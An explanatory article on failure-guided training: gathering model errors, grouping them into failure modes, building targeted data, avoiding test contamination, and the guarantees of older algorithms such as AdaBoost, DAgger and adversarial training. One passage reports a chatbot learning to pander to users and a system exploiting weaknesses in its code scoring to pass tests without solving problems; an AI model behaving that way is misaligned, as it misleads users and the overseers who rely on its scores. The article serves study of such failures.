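# Training AI models on their own failures: methods, tests and limits

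## How observed failures are fed back into training

In failure-guided training, developers find out where an AI model goes wrong and use those failures to decide what to train it on next. A failure is any output or action that a stated test or judge marks as wrong or unwanted. Engineers use this method for image recognition, self-driving cars, chatbots and programs that operate other software. The details vary widely, but developers nearly always test the model, gather its errors, look for what the errors have in common, prepare training aimed at them, and test again.

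### Models, training and tests

A model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and only slightly on rules that a programmer wrote. It learns from examples, called training data, such as texts, pictures, or questions with their right answers. When the model gets an example wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights a little to bring the next attempt closer. The training objective is the quantity that the algorithm improves in this way, such as how well the model's answers match the given ones.

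The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several stages in the training of large models. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months and gives the model its broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples; in supervised fine-tuning, these usually include answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and a reward makes good outputs more likely and bad ones less likely. The reward depends on a verifier, which is the rule, program, person or other model that decides whether an answer is right. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers have good reason to fix failures in the later stages, where they typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

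A test set consists of examples that developers keep out of training and use only for measurement. They need one because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. The test set should measure generalisation, which is how well the model does on examples it was not trained on.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a heating company uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, to separate customer messages that report a fault from those that need no action. The developers test it on 1,000 new messages and it gets 80 wrong, an accuracy of 92%. One developer reads the 80 errors and notices that 30 involve negation. For example, the classifier sends "The boiler is not broken any more" to the repair team, probably because nearly all the training messages containing "broken" reported a fault.

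Real classifiers have shown the same pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) examined a version of BERT, an early language model, that classified sentences as positive or negative with 92.7% accuracy on its usual test. It failed on 74.0% of sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". A commercial service failed on 76.4% of much simpler negations.

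Newer models still mishandle negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models pairs of questions that differed only by a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37 to 71% of cases. The figure was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

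### The loop, step by step

To test the model, the developers decide which inputs to try and what counts as a correct output. Correctness is easy to judge for the heating company, since a person has labelled every message and the verifier only compares the model's label with the person's. It is much harder to judge for a chatbot's advice, because two careful judges may disagree.

Some of the wrong answers collected for training are flukes. To exclude them, *MedQ-Engine* (2026), a procedure for models that assess the quality of medical images, runs the model several times on each item and counts a failure only if the error rate passes a threshold. In other cases, the model is right and the label is wrong. *WeVisOne-VL* (Liang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent's WeChat team trained a model that locates objects in pictures. When the model and a label disagreed, the team reviewed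 the example and changed the label only if it found a defect. If a clerk had mislabelled five of a heating company's 80 messages, for example, training a classifier on those "corrections" would teach it the clerk's mistakes.

A failure mode is a group of failures that share a describable cause or circumstance. Liang and colleagues sort errors by the object concerned, its size, whether something hides part of it, the task and the type of mistake, and then pick representative cases. The description matters because the same 30 messages could be filed under "negation", "faults that are already fixed" or "messages containing the word *broken*", and each heading would lead to different training examples.

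Counting failures alone is a poor way to decide which ones to fix. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 messages contain a negation and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong. That is an error rate of 25%, against about 6% for the other 880 messages, which points to a real weakness. But three missed reports of a gas leak could matter more than all 30 of those errors. *DriveFoundry* (2026), on autonomous driving, lists severity among its criteria for setting priorities, along with coverage of road scenes, disagreement between models and the cost of labelling.

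Targeted data are training examples that developers select or generate because of an observed failure. The developers decide what these examples should look like and who or what confirms that their answers are correct.

Developers must decide which model each round of training starts from. *MM-DataLoop* (2026), which deals with models that handle both images and text, returns to the original model every round and trains a new set of add-on weights. *LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) continues from the model that the last round produced. Returning to the original model keeps damage from a bad round out of the weights, but developers then have to retrain the model on what it learned in earlier rounds.

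**Test again.** After retesting, the developers keep the new model, discard it or repeat the cycle. They also check for regressions, which are things the model got right before the repair and gets wrong after it. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a fixed policy for this decision in an automated system that retrains small language models. If the score is below 0.80, the system rebuilds the training data. Between 0.80 and 0.95, it first adjusts the training settings, and above 0.95 it adds two or three examples for each remaining failure pattern. If the score drops, it returns to the earlier version. These thresholds are rules of thumb. At 0.92, the heating company's classifier would get new training settings before anyone wrote new messages about negation, even though its errors clearly cluster there.

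The feedback loop has no built-in stopping point. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) ran an early version on a program that detects cars in road pictures. An image generator produced scenes until it had enough counterexamples, which are inputs the current model gets wrong, and some of these were used in the next round of training. Finding them took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. The team abandoned the fourth round after more than 50 hours. They took the growing difficulty as an informal sign that the model had become more reliable. That is reasonable for the scenes the generator could produce, but it had only 35 backgrounds and 36 car models to combine, so the search could not find failures outside that range.

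### Three ways a failure can steer training

Much supervised training comes down to making one sum as small as possible:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training example, $y_i$ is its correct answer, and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the answer given by the model with weights $\theta$. The function $\ell$ gives the penalty for the difference between the two answers, and $w_i$ sets how much the example counts. Developers can respond to a failure by changing the $w_i$, adding new pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, or changing $\ell$.

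Reweighting means changing the $w_i$. The developers leave the data as they are and make the troublesome examples count for more, usually by showing them to the model more often. Boosting, a family of algorithms from the 1990s, is based on this idea. Liang and colleagues reweight examples whose labels a review has confirmed. Reweighting takes little effort, but it can only emphasize what the training data already contain. If the company's data include four messages of the "not broken any more" kind, the classifier will only see the same four more often.

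The second option is to collect or generate new examples. Liang and colleagues use an image the model failed on to search for similar ones, Dreossi and colleagues render new scenes, and recent pipelines have a language model write the examples. It is difficult to get enough variety. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) warns that a language model working from a single failure easily produces near-duplicates, with the same names and structure in slightly different words. Its remedy is to describe the mechanism of the failure separately from the case that exposed it, and to generate new examples from both.

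Sometimes the data are fine but the training rewards the wrong thing. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of research priorities in AI safety, describes a chatbot that learns to pander to its users' opinions because its training rewarded answers that users approve of. Training it on more conversations scored the same way would make this worse. The survey also mentions a system that found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and passed the tests without solving the problems. In that case, the training environment needs fixing, meaning the tasks the model is given and the checks on its work.

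Yoon and colleagues also changed the training objective, after tracing how models process negated questions. They found that models mostly suppress the original answer, but often too weakly when they are confident of it. The new objective therefore requires a larger shift in preference the more confident the model was. It reduced negation failures and did less harm to other abilities than the standard fine-tuning methods they compared it with.

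*DriveFoundry* matches the remedy to the type of failure. The driving system proposes several manoeuvres and then ranks them. If the right manoeuvre is missing from the list, the developers add training examples of it. If it is on the list but ranks too low, they review the judgments of consequence and value behind the ranking. If a manoeuvre is physically impossible for the car, they review the recorded facts of the scene and the rules that check those facts.

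### Why the 30 messages are not enough

If the heating company's classifier is trained on the 30 misread messages with corrected labels, it could fit all 30 in at least three ways. It could memorise the individual messages, learn that any message containing "not" needs no action, or learn what the developers want, which is that a negated fault is not a fault. Nothing in the 30 messages favours the third.

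The second lesson would be harmful, because "the heating is still not working" also contains "not" but does report a fault. If the old classifier handled that message correctly, the message is a boundary example, which resembles the failures but for which the old behaviour was right. Without such examples in the training data, the repair may well overcorrect and cause a regression.

A model may also memorize its training examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) fine-tuned a model on mathematical tasks with deliberately altered rules, using 2,500 sets of eight worked examples for each rule. The model did well on its training data but largely failed on new instances of the same tasks. All the training examples came from a single random seed, so a lack of variety may partly explain the failure.

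Adding newly written variants of failed items to the training data helps somewhat more than repeating the items. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods, with the same amount of data for each, while training a model to call software tools. On a standard test of tool use, the model trained with variants scored 73.00 against 72.38 in the second round, and 74.34 against 73.43 in the third. These gaps are less than a point on one benchmark, so they suggest that variants are better but don't show by how much.

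Training on the 30 messages also means they can no longer fairly test the classifier. Suppose the classifier memorises them and changes in no other way. It would then make 50 errors on the original 1,000 messages, and its measured accuracy would rise from 92% to 95%. Its accuracy on the next 1,000 customer messages would still be about 92%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced an extreme form of this effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They pre-trained small language models on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. With around 100 copies, scores on the test jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to practically zero, the same level as models that had never seen the test. A model can therefore score near the maximum without being able to solve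 such problems. Because models of this size can hardly do mathematics at all, the result is weak evidence about whether a larger model would also have learned the method.

The company needs a held-out test, one whose items and results played no part in making or choosing the repair. Test results can influence a repair even if none of the test questions enter the training data. In *MM-DataLoop*, for example, the scores on five benchmarks feed into the plan for the next round. Liang and colleagues reserve a fixed set of images for monitoring and don't use it for training or for tuning thresholds. They also keep near-duplicates of an image together, either all in the reserved set or all outside it. A stricter arrangement is to let somebody else hold the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched such a programme in July 2026, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation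 (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). Developers submit their models, and the institute keeps the test data. The programme began with three tests and results from one model.

### Two meanings of "general"

"General" means different things when applied to repairs and to procedures. A repair is general to the degree that it works on cases beyond those it was built from. After its repair, the heating company's classifier might handle new messages that say "not broken any more" but still misclassify "the leak has stopped" or a negation in Spanish. Dreossi and colleagues tested for a modest degree of generality by training on half of their counterexamples and testing on the other half. With the best mix in the first round, precision (the share of detections that were right) on the unused half rose from 70% to 82%, and recall (the share of cars found) rose from 80% to 92%. The repair carried over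 to new pictures from the same generator, but the team left photographs of real roads to future work.

A general procedure is one that works on many tasks without redesign. The loops described above are similar in outline, but the heating company could not use Tencent's without changing it, because grouping by object size and hidden parts does not apply to text, and neither does searching for similar images. A general procedure also does not guarantee a general repair. It might run unchanged on a hundred tasks and leave a narrow, memorised patch on each of them. Conversely, a specialist who spends a month on negation alone might produce a repair that holds in almost every case, using a method that is no use for anything else.

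## Older algorithms that train on errors, and what they guarantee

The heating company cannot know in advance how many rounds of correction its classifier will need, or whether any number will be enough. Researchers have proved answers to such questions for some simpler algorithms that also train on errors. Five of these algorithms, dating from the 1980s to the 2010s, use early versions of much of what developers do today, including collecting counterexamples and asking an expert for corrections. Each proof depends on certain conditions, several of which do not hold for large language models.

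### Learning from counterexamples

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies a learner that starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is true. The learner proposes a rule to an oracle, an imagined source of perfect answers. Angluin calls this proposal an equivalence query. If the rule is right, the oracle accepts it. If not, the oracle returns a counterexample and the learner proposes another rule.

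In one of Angluin's examples, the learner must learn when one poker hand beats another. If it proposes that the first hand wins whenever two or three of its cards have equal value, the oracle might return a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, where the first hand loses. Or it might return two hands without a pair, where the first wins because its highest card is a queen and the other's is a jack. The learner can't influence which counterexample it gets, so a guarantee has to hold for the least helpful one.

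In the halving algorithm, the learner's proposal gives, for every possible input, the majority answer among the remaining candidates. If the oracle returns a counterexample, the majority was wrong on that input, and the learner crosses out every candidate that gave the majority answer. That removes at least half of the list, so after $k$ counterexamples at most $N/2^k$ of the original $N$ candidates are left. The learner therefore needs at most $\log_2 N$ counterexamples, rounded down. For a million candidates that is 19, because $1{,}000{,}000/2^{19}$ is about 1.9, so at most one candidate is left.

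This works only if the true rule is on the list. Otherwise the learner may cross out candidates until none remain. The labels must also be correct, because a single wrong one makes the learner cross out the true rule for good. Finally, the oracle must be able to expose every error, which is hard for a human expert.

Angluin therefore suggests random tests as a practical substitute for the oracle. The learner checks its $i$-th proposal on

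$$q_i=\left\lceil \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+i\ln 2\right)\right\rceil$$

labelled examples drawn at random. It treats any mismatch as a counterexample and stops if it finds none. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule it ends up with is wrong on less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs from the same source. For an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the first proposal needs 369 tests and the twentieth needs 1,686, because every further proposal is another chance to pass by luck. The learner gives up exact correctness in return. A rule that fails on one input in a thousand will often pass, and the guarantee lapses if people later send different kinds of input.

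Another drawback of the majority vote is that it may not match any of the candidate rules. A learner that can only propose rules from the list may need as many as $N-1$ counterexamples. Suppose exactly one of a million keys opens a lock. If the learner proposes key 1 and the oracle replies that key 1 doesn't fit, that eliminates only one candidate. A majority vote would propose that no key fits, and the oracle could refute that only by identifying the right key.

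Developers of neural networks are usually in the restricted position, because each update gives them another setting of the same weights. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, which applies Angluin's model to systems that developers release, observe and update. They also show that a majority vote among candidates can produce an invalid result. For example, if the candidate rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, most put A before B, B before C, and C before A, and no ranking can satisfy all three.

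The restriction slows the learner much less if nobody picks the counterexamples maliciously. If the learner proposes key 1 and the truth is key 9, the two rules disagree only about those keys. An oracle that chooses between them at random reveals the right key half the time, so the learner needs about two counterexamples on average instead of up to 999,999. Braverman and colleagues prove a general version for oracles whose choice would stay the same if the proposal and the truth were swapped. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the Littlestone dimension, $d$. This is the length of the longest series of questions, each depending on the answers before it, in which either of two answers always remains possible. $d$ is at most $\log_2 N$.

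Their theorem assumes a finite list of candidates and a learner that knows how the oracle picks its counterexamples. With infinitely many keys, no limit holds for all of them, even if the counterexamples are random, because there is always a key so far down the list that random counterexamples almost never reveal it.

They also analyse a situation familiar from chatbots, where users flag an answer as wrong without giving the right one. With two possible labels this makes no difference, since ruling out one leaves the other. With $k$ labels, the bound on the number of rounds rises to the order of $d\,k\log k$, and for some sets of candidates no learner can do better. For a thousand labels, $k \log k$ is in the thousands, and a chatbot can give far more than a thousand different replies. In this model, then, giving the right answer is much more useful than only flagging the wrong one.

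Even when the bound is small, the vote can be impossible to carry out because realistic lists of candidates are too long to write down. Angluin gives a shortcut for rules made up of short conditions that must all hold. The learner starts with a rule containing every possible condition. After each counterexample, it removes the conditions that the example violates. The resulting rule agrees with the majority vote on every input, and the learner never has to list the candidates.

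### AdaBoost

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, works on a fixed set of labelled examples, so it can find errors by comparing answers with labels and needs no oracle. It also needs a weak learner, which is any training method that returns a rule better than a coin flip, whatever weights the examples carry.

In the simplest case there are two labels, and the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Give all the examples equal weights $w_i$ that add up to 1.
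2. Have the weak learner produce a rule, and add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong. This sum is the rule's weighted error, $e_t$.
3. Compute $\beta_t=e_t/(1-e_t)$ and update the weights:

$$w_i \leftarrow \begin{cases}\beta_t\, w_i & \text{if the rule is right on example } i\\ w_i & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again, and return to step 2.
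5. After $T$ rounds, combine all the rules in a vote in which rule $t$ counts for $\log(1/\beta_t)$.

Suppose the heating company has 1,000 messages and the first rule gets 300 of them wrong. Then $e_1$ is 0.3 and $\beta_1$ is 3/7. The 300 errors keep their combined weight of 0.3, and the combined weight of the 700 correct answers falls from 0.7 to 0.3. After rescaling, each group has half of the total weight. The first rule now does no better than a coin flip on the weighted messages, so the weak learner has to find a different rule.

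The combined vote's error on the training examples is at most

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} 2\sqrt{e_t(1-e_t)}$$

If every rule has a weighted error of 0.3, each factor is about 0.917. After 50 rounds the bound is about 0.0128, so the vote misclassifies at most 12 of the 1,000 messages. After 80 rounds the bound is below one in a thousand, so the vote must classify all of them correctly.

The proof compares how fast two weights shrink, ignoring the rescaling. In each round, the total weight of all examples falls to 0.6 of what it was, because the misclassified examples keep their 0.3 while the correctly classified ones drop from 0.7 to 0.3. An example that the final vote gets wrong was wrong in at least half of the rounds and kept its full weight in each of them, so on average its weight is multiplied by at least $\sqrt{3/7}$, about 0.655, per round. The total shrinks faster than that, so the maximum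 possible share of such examples falls by a factor of 0.6/0.655, or about 0.917, per round.

The guarantee depends on the weak learner continuing to beat chance, which typically gets harder as the weight shifts to difficult examples. If the weighted error were 0.45 in every round, the bound on training error after 50 rounds would be 0.78, which is barely useful. Mislabeled examples also cause trouble because they keep gaining weight.

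The theorem also covers only the training examples. A separate bound applies to new messages from the same source, but it gets looser with more rounds because a vote among many rules can fit more chance patterns in the training data. AdaBoost also adds new rules to the vote rather than repairing existing ones, so the company would end up running 50 rules on each message.

### Hard negative mining

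A program that looks for faces in a photograph may check thousands of small regions, nearly all of which contain no face. In *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) report that some older detectors had 100,000 background examples for every object. Most of those examples are easy, so training on all of them wastes time.

The usual remedy, hard negative mining, goes back at least to Sung and Poggio's face detectors of the mid-1990s. The developers train the detector on all the faces and a small random set of background regions. They then run it on more pictures, add its false alarms to the training set as "not a face", and train again. These false alarms are the "hard negatives". Rowley, Baluja and Kanade used the same procedure for a neural network in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*. It spared them from choosing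 non-face examples by hand, which is difficult because almost anything can be a non-face.

A version of this procedure provably converges for support vector machines, a type of classifier popular before deep learning. It alternates between training the model fully on a small working set and updating that set. Each update adds hard examples, which the model gets wrong or only barely right, and may remove examples that the model gets right by a safe margin. The procedure ends when the rest of the data contains no hard examples.

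The procedure works because a support vector machine's loss is zero for examples beyond the margin, so leaving them out cannot change the best solution. The training problem is also convex, which means roughly that the loss is bowl-shaped, with no low points other than the lowest. Every useful addition to the working set raises the lowest loss the model can reach on it, so the procedure never returns to an earlier working set. Since a finite dataset has only finitely many working sets, the procedure must eventually stop.

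The proof guarantees only that the final model is the same one the developers would have got by training on the entire dataset, including its labelling mistakes. Mining saves computation, but the proof gives no reason to expect better accuracy on new pictures. Shrivastava and colleagues note that the procedure had no convergence proof for other kinds of model, and that developers usually ran it only once for those models.

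Pausing training to search for errors is slow when a neural network needs hundreds of thousands of small updates. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore moved the search inside each update, a method they call online hard example mining. At every step, the detector processes two images with about 4,000 candidate regions in total and computes its loss on each region. The algorithm removes near-duplicate regions to avoid counting the same mistake several times, then updates the weights using only the 64 highest-loss regions left in each image.

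The detectors are now a decade old, but their results include a useful comparison. Selecting the hard regions raised mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects without false alarms, from 67.2 to 69.9 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, from 65.7 to 69.8 on the 2012 edition, and from 19.7 to 22.6 on the harder COCO benchmark. Training on a batch of 2,048 regions without selecting the hard ones reached only 68.7 on VOC 2007, so training on the hardest 128 worked better than using sixteen times as many.

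However, the comparison used equal numbers of training steps, not equal computing time. On the larger of their two networks, a step took about 1.0 second with mining and 0.57 without. The average also masks a loss on VOC 2007, where the score for aeroplanes fell from 74.6 to 71.2 while the score for bottles rose from 37.8 to 46.5.

### DAgger

A detector's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next one. But when a program drives a car or plays a game, each action changes its next input, so a mistake can affect its later inputs. Language models have this problem too, since they write each word based on the words they have already written.

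Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) studied how mistakes compound in imitation learning in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates a task, and a model, called a policy, trains to choose the action that the expert chose in each situation, or state. For example, a good driver keeps to the middle of the road and so never demonstrates how to get back from the edge. If the policy makes a small mistake and drifts outwards, it reaches states that the demonstrations did not cover, where it is likely to make more mistakes and drift further.

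Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, and each step of the task costs at most 1. Over $T$ steps, the extra cost can be as high as $\epsilon T^2$, because the policy has roughly $T$ chances to make a mistake, each with probability $\epsilon$, and each mistake can affect up to $T$ later steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a 100-step task, the extra cost can reach 10 out of a possible 100. If each mistake affected only its own step, it would be 0.1. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, so it is not just a weakness of the proof.

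The DAgger algorithm (short for "dataset aggregation") has the expert label the states that the policy visits. The first policy trains on the expert's demonstrations. That policy then runs, and the expert labels each state it reached with the right action. The developers add these labelled states to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat the process. After a set number of rounds, they keep the policy that does best in validation. In early rounds the expert may choose the actions some of the time, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that later policies will never reach.

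After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

where $J(\hat\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost, $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, and $O(1)$ stands for an amount that does not grow with $T$. The number $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss that the best single policy could achieve over the states collected in all $N$ rounds. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

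The bound $uT\epsilon$ comes from comparing trips in which the policy drives for the first $t$ steps and the expert drives the rest. Letting the policy drive one more step matters only if it chooses a different action from the expert's at that step. In the states the policy itself reaches, this happens with an average probability of $\epsilon$, and it makes the result worse by at most $u$. It takes $T$ of these one-step changes to get from a trip driven entirely by the expert to one driven entirely by the policy, so the total difference is at most $uT\epsilon$.

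The improvement from $T^2$ to $T$ therefore depends on $u$ being small, which means that the expert must be able to recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. The two error rates are also measured on different states. Matching the expert may be easy in the middle of the road and much harder at the edge, in which case $\epsilon_N$ will be larger than $\epsilon$. The proof also requires either a strongly convex loss or another learning method whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed policy. Training a deep network does not generally meet this condition.

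The experiments are from the same period and used simple linear models. In a kart-racing game, the policy trained only on the expert's driving did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed a recovery. DAgger collected one lap per round, and after 15 rounds its policy no longer fell off the track. The game put fallen karts back in the middle of the track, so mistakes were easy to recover from. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed the character standing against one. Policies trained on the states they had visited themselves learned to get free.

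### Adversarial training

DAgger's developers wait for the policy to get into trouble. In adversarial training, they search for the trouble deliberately, by looking for a small change to an input that makes the model fail. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) expresses the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

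Here $x$ is an input such as a picture, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is a change to the picture from a set $\mathcal S$ of permitted changes. The inner part of the formula finds the permitted change that gives the model with weights $\theta$ the highest loss $L$. The outer part finds the weights that minimize the average of this worst loss over inputs from the distribution $\mathcal D$.

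In practice the training algorithm alternates between the two. It adjusts a picture step by step to raise the loss, staying within the permitted changes. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture, keeping the original label.

After each update, a different change may become the worst one, so the algorithm could cycle between errors without lowering the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which an update does lower it. If the search has found the true maximum, and there is only one, then a small enough step that lowers the loss at that point also lowers the worst-case loss. Suppose three permitted changes give losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A small update based on the third lowers the maximum. If the search had stopped at the second, the update might lower the 0.5 but leave the 0.9 unchanged or even raise it.

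Finding the true maximum is the hard part. The usual search follows the slope of the loss uphill and stops where the slope is zero, which may be at a saddle, where the loss still rises in some other direction, like a mountain pass. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) points out that the ordinary search cannot distinguish a saddle from a peak, and proposes a small push to move the search off the saddle. Even a peak may be only the highest point nearby, in which case the theorem applies to that neighbourhood and not to the full set of permitted changes.

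The theorem also assumes a smooth loss, which many neural networks don't have. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* uses experiments to argue that the theorem's conclusion still holds in practice. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, proved that their training algorithm converges to the solution with the lowest worst-case loss. Their proof requires a loss that is convex in the weights and concave in the changes to the input, so that any local minimum over the weights or local maximum over the input changes is also a global one. Deep networks don't meet this requirement, so when they applied the algorithm to them, they relied on benchmark results.

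Even a perfect solution guarantees protection only against the changes in $\mathcal S$. For pictures, researchers often permit tiny changes to each pixel, which leave a cat recognisable. Text has no natural equivalent, because adding the single word "not" to a customer's message can turn a fault report into its opposite and make the original label wrong.

### Which assumptions a large language model breaks

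Nobody can check everything people might ask a chatbot and certify that no error is left. Users, testers and automatic searches find some failures, but this is not equivalent to having Angluin's oracle or a true maximum. Where a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs or code that has to pass tests, developers can recognise errors reliably, but they still have to find the inputs that cause them.

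Correct labels are also scarce outside such areas, since careful judges may disagree about a chatbot's advice. The task changes too, as people find new uses for the model and developers revise their rules about what it should refuse. Even the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change after an election. A counterexample from last year may conflict with one from today, and a learner that treated both as correct would rule out every candidate.

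A large model comes closest to meeting the assumption that the model class is rich enough, since some setting of its weights could probably do most of what developers want. But that richness makes the counting bound too large to be useful. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has up to $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so the halving algorithm could need 128 billion counterexamples, even if it were possible to compute the vote over all those settings. Training also may not find a good setting even if one exists.

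| Algorithm | How it finds errors | Correct labels | Fixed task | Model class | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving algorithm | An oracle exposes any remaining error | Essential: one wrong label can eliminate the truth | One true rule | Must include the true rule | At most $\log_2 N$ counterexamples |
| AdaBoost | Comparison with a labelled training set | Needed for the result to be useful; the bound only concerns agreement with the labels | One fixed set of examples | Weak rules must beat chance under every weighting | Low error on the training examples |
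| Hard negative mining (support vector machines) | A search through the whole training set | Same as for AdaBoost | One fixed, finite dataset | Convex training problem | The same model as training on all the data |
| DAgger | An expert labels the states that the policy visits | The expert must act well and be able to recover from mistakes | Same environment and expert throughout | Must include a policy with low loss on all the collected states | Extra cost of order $\epsilon T$ when recovery is quick |
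| Adversarial training | A search finds the worst permitted change | Permitted changes must not alter the right answer | One fixed set of permitted changes | Must be able to fit the altered inputs | A small step lowers the worst-case loss |
| **Large language model** | **Fails:** no search covers all inputs | **Often fails** outside checkable tasks | **Fails:** uses, rules and facts change | **Largely holds**, but the class is too large for the counting bound and training is not convex | **None of the above for the model as a whole** |

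## Finding failures and sorting them into kinds

Developers can only repair the failures they find, and what they find depends heavily on where they look.

### Where failures come from

Most developers start with test sets, because the right answers come with the questions. But a test set contains only what somebody thought to include, and one overall score can hide large changes in particular skills, as Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differences That Matter*. Fixed tests also go out of date because, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *ProbeLLM*, each new version of a model makes different mistakes while the questions stay the same. Scores can also depend on how the questions are formatted. When Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, reformatted 1,500 logical reasoning questions without changing their meaning, the accuracy of Tülu 3, an openly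 published language model, fell by 14%.

Real use exposes failures that nobody thought to test for. According to Murray and colleagues, developers typically see the full range only after release, and even then users report only what they notice. A customer of the heating company will soon phone if a fault report goes unanswered, but someone who gets a plausible wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. Logs also contain the unnoticed errors, but they aren't labelled, so someone still has to look for them.

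Human testers can follow a hunch and judge answers that no program can check. But they mostly look for failures they already suspect, and Liu and colleagues consider human testing too slow and expensive for large-scale use.

Simulators and image generators produce test cases in bulk. *Defuse* (2021) describes an early technique that trains a generator on an image classifier's training data, makes variations of a picture the classifier gets right, and looks for variations that change its answer. People then supply the correct labels. The search is limited to images the generator can produce, and the road scenes of Dreossi and colleagues have the same kind of limit. Liu and colleagues had an image generator redraw diagrams, but training on the results lowered their model's score, probably because the new diagrams were inaccurate.

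A language model can write test questions on almost any subject, but Murray and colleagues suspect that models used this way explore less widely when they start from prepared scenarios. A question may also be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so that a sensible answer counts as a failure. To avoid this, ProbeLLM, built by Huang and colleagues, asks only questions with checkable answers, and the model that writes them can search the web and run code to confirm each one. ProbeLLM divides its effort between new topics and small variations on earlier questions. It favours earlier questions that it has seldom tried or whose variations have often caused failures. Starting from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, it produced questions that Grok 4.1 Fast got wrong 47% of the time and the small model Llama 3.1 8B got wrong 86% of the time. These figures measure how well the search finds errors,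 and ordinary users would presumably encounter far fewer.

### From single errors to failure modes

Huang and colleagues define a failure mode by how the model fails, not by the input's subject. A model might drop a minus sign in one algebra question, misread a condition in another, and drop a minus sign again in a physics question. Sorting by subject would group the two algebra errors and separate the dropped minus signs, which are the same kind of failure.

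Researchers who study image models call this problem slice discovery. A slice is a set of inputs with something in common, such as photos of stop signs in snow. A slice discovery algorithm searches labelled data for slices where the image model makes many errors, without anyone specifying the slices in advance. It typically compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for each input so that similar inputs get similar numbers.

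Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a single direction in which images get harder. They run a classifier on labelled images it was not trained on and compute an embedding $\phi(x)$ of each image with CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and text in the same space. For each class, they then train a linear support vector machine to predict whether the classifier was right:

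$$s(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)+b$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $s(x)$ tends to be positive for images the classifier got right and negative for those it got wrong. Moving an image's embedding in the direction $-w$ therefore makes failure more likely. The support vector machine is tested on images left out of its training to measure how strong the pattern is. If the errors have nothing simple in common, it will predict them poorly.

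The method can also use CLIP to describe the direction in words. It subtracts the embedding of a generic caption, such as "a photo of a person", from the embedding of a specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". It then rescales the difference to length 1 and scores it with the same $w$ and $b$. The caption with the most negative score best describes the hard images.

In one test, the classifier learned to sort faces into "young" and "old" from data in which most old faces were men and most young ones were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. In another test, Jain and colleagues removed most examples of one type from each of 20 classes, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". The top caption named that type in 80% of the classes.

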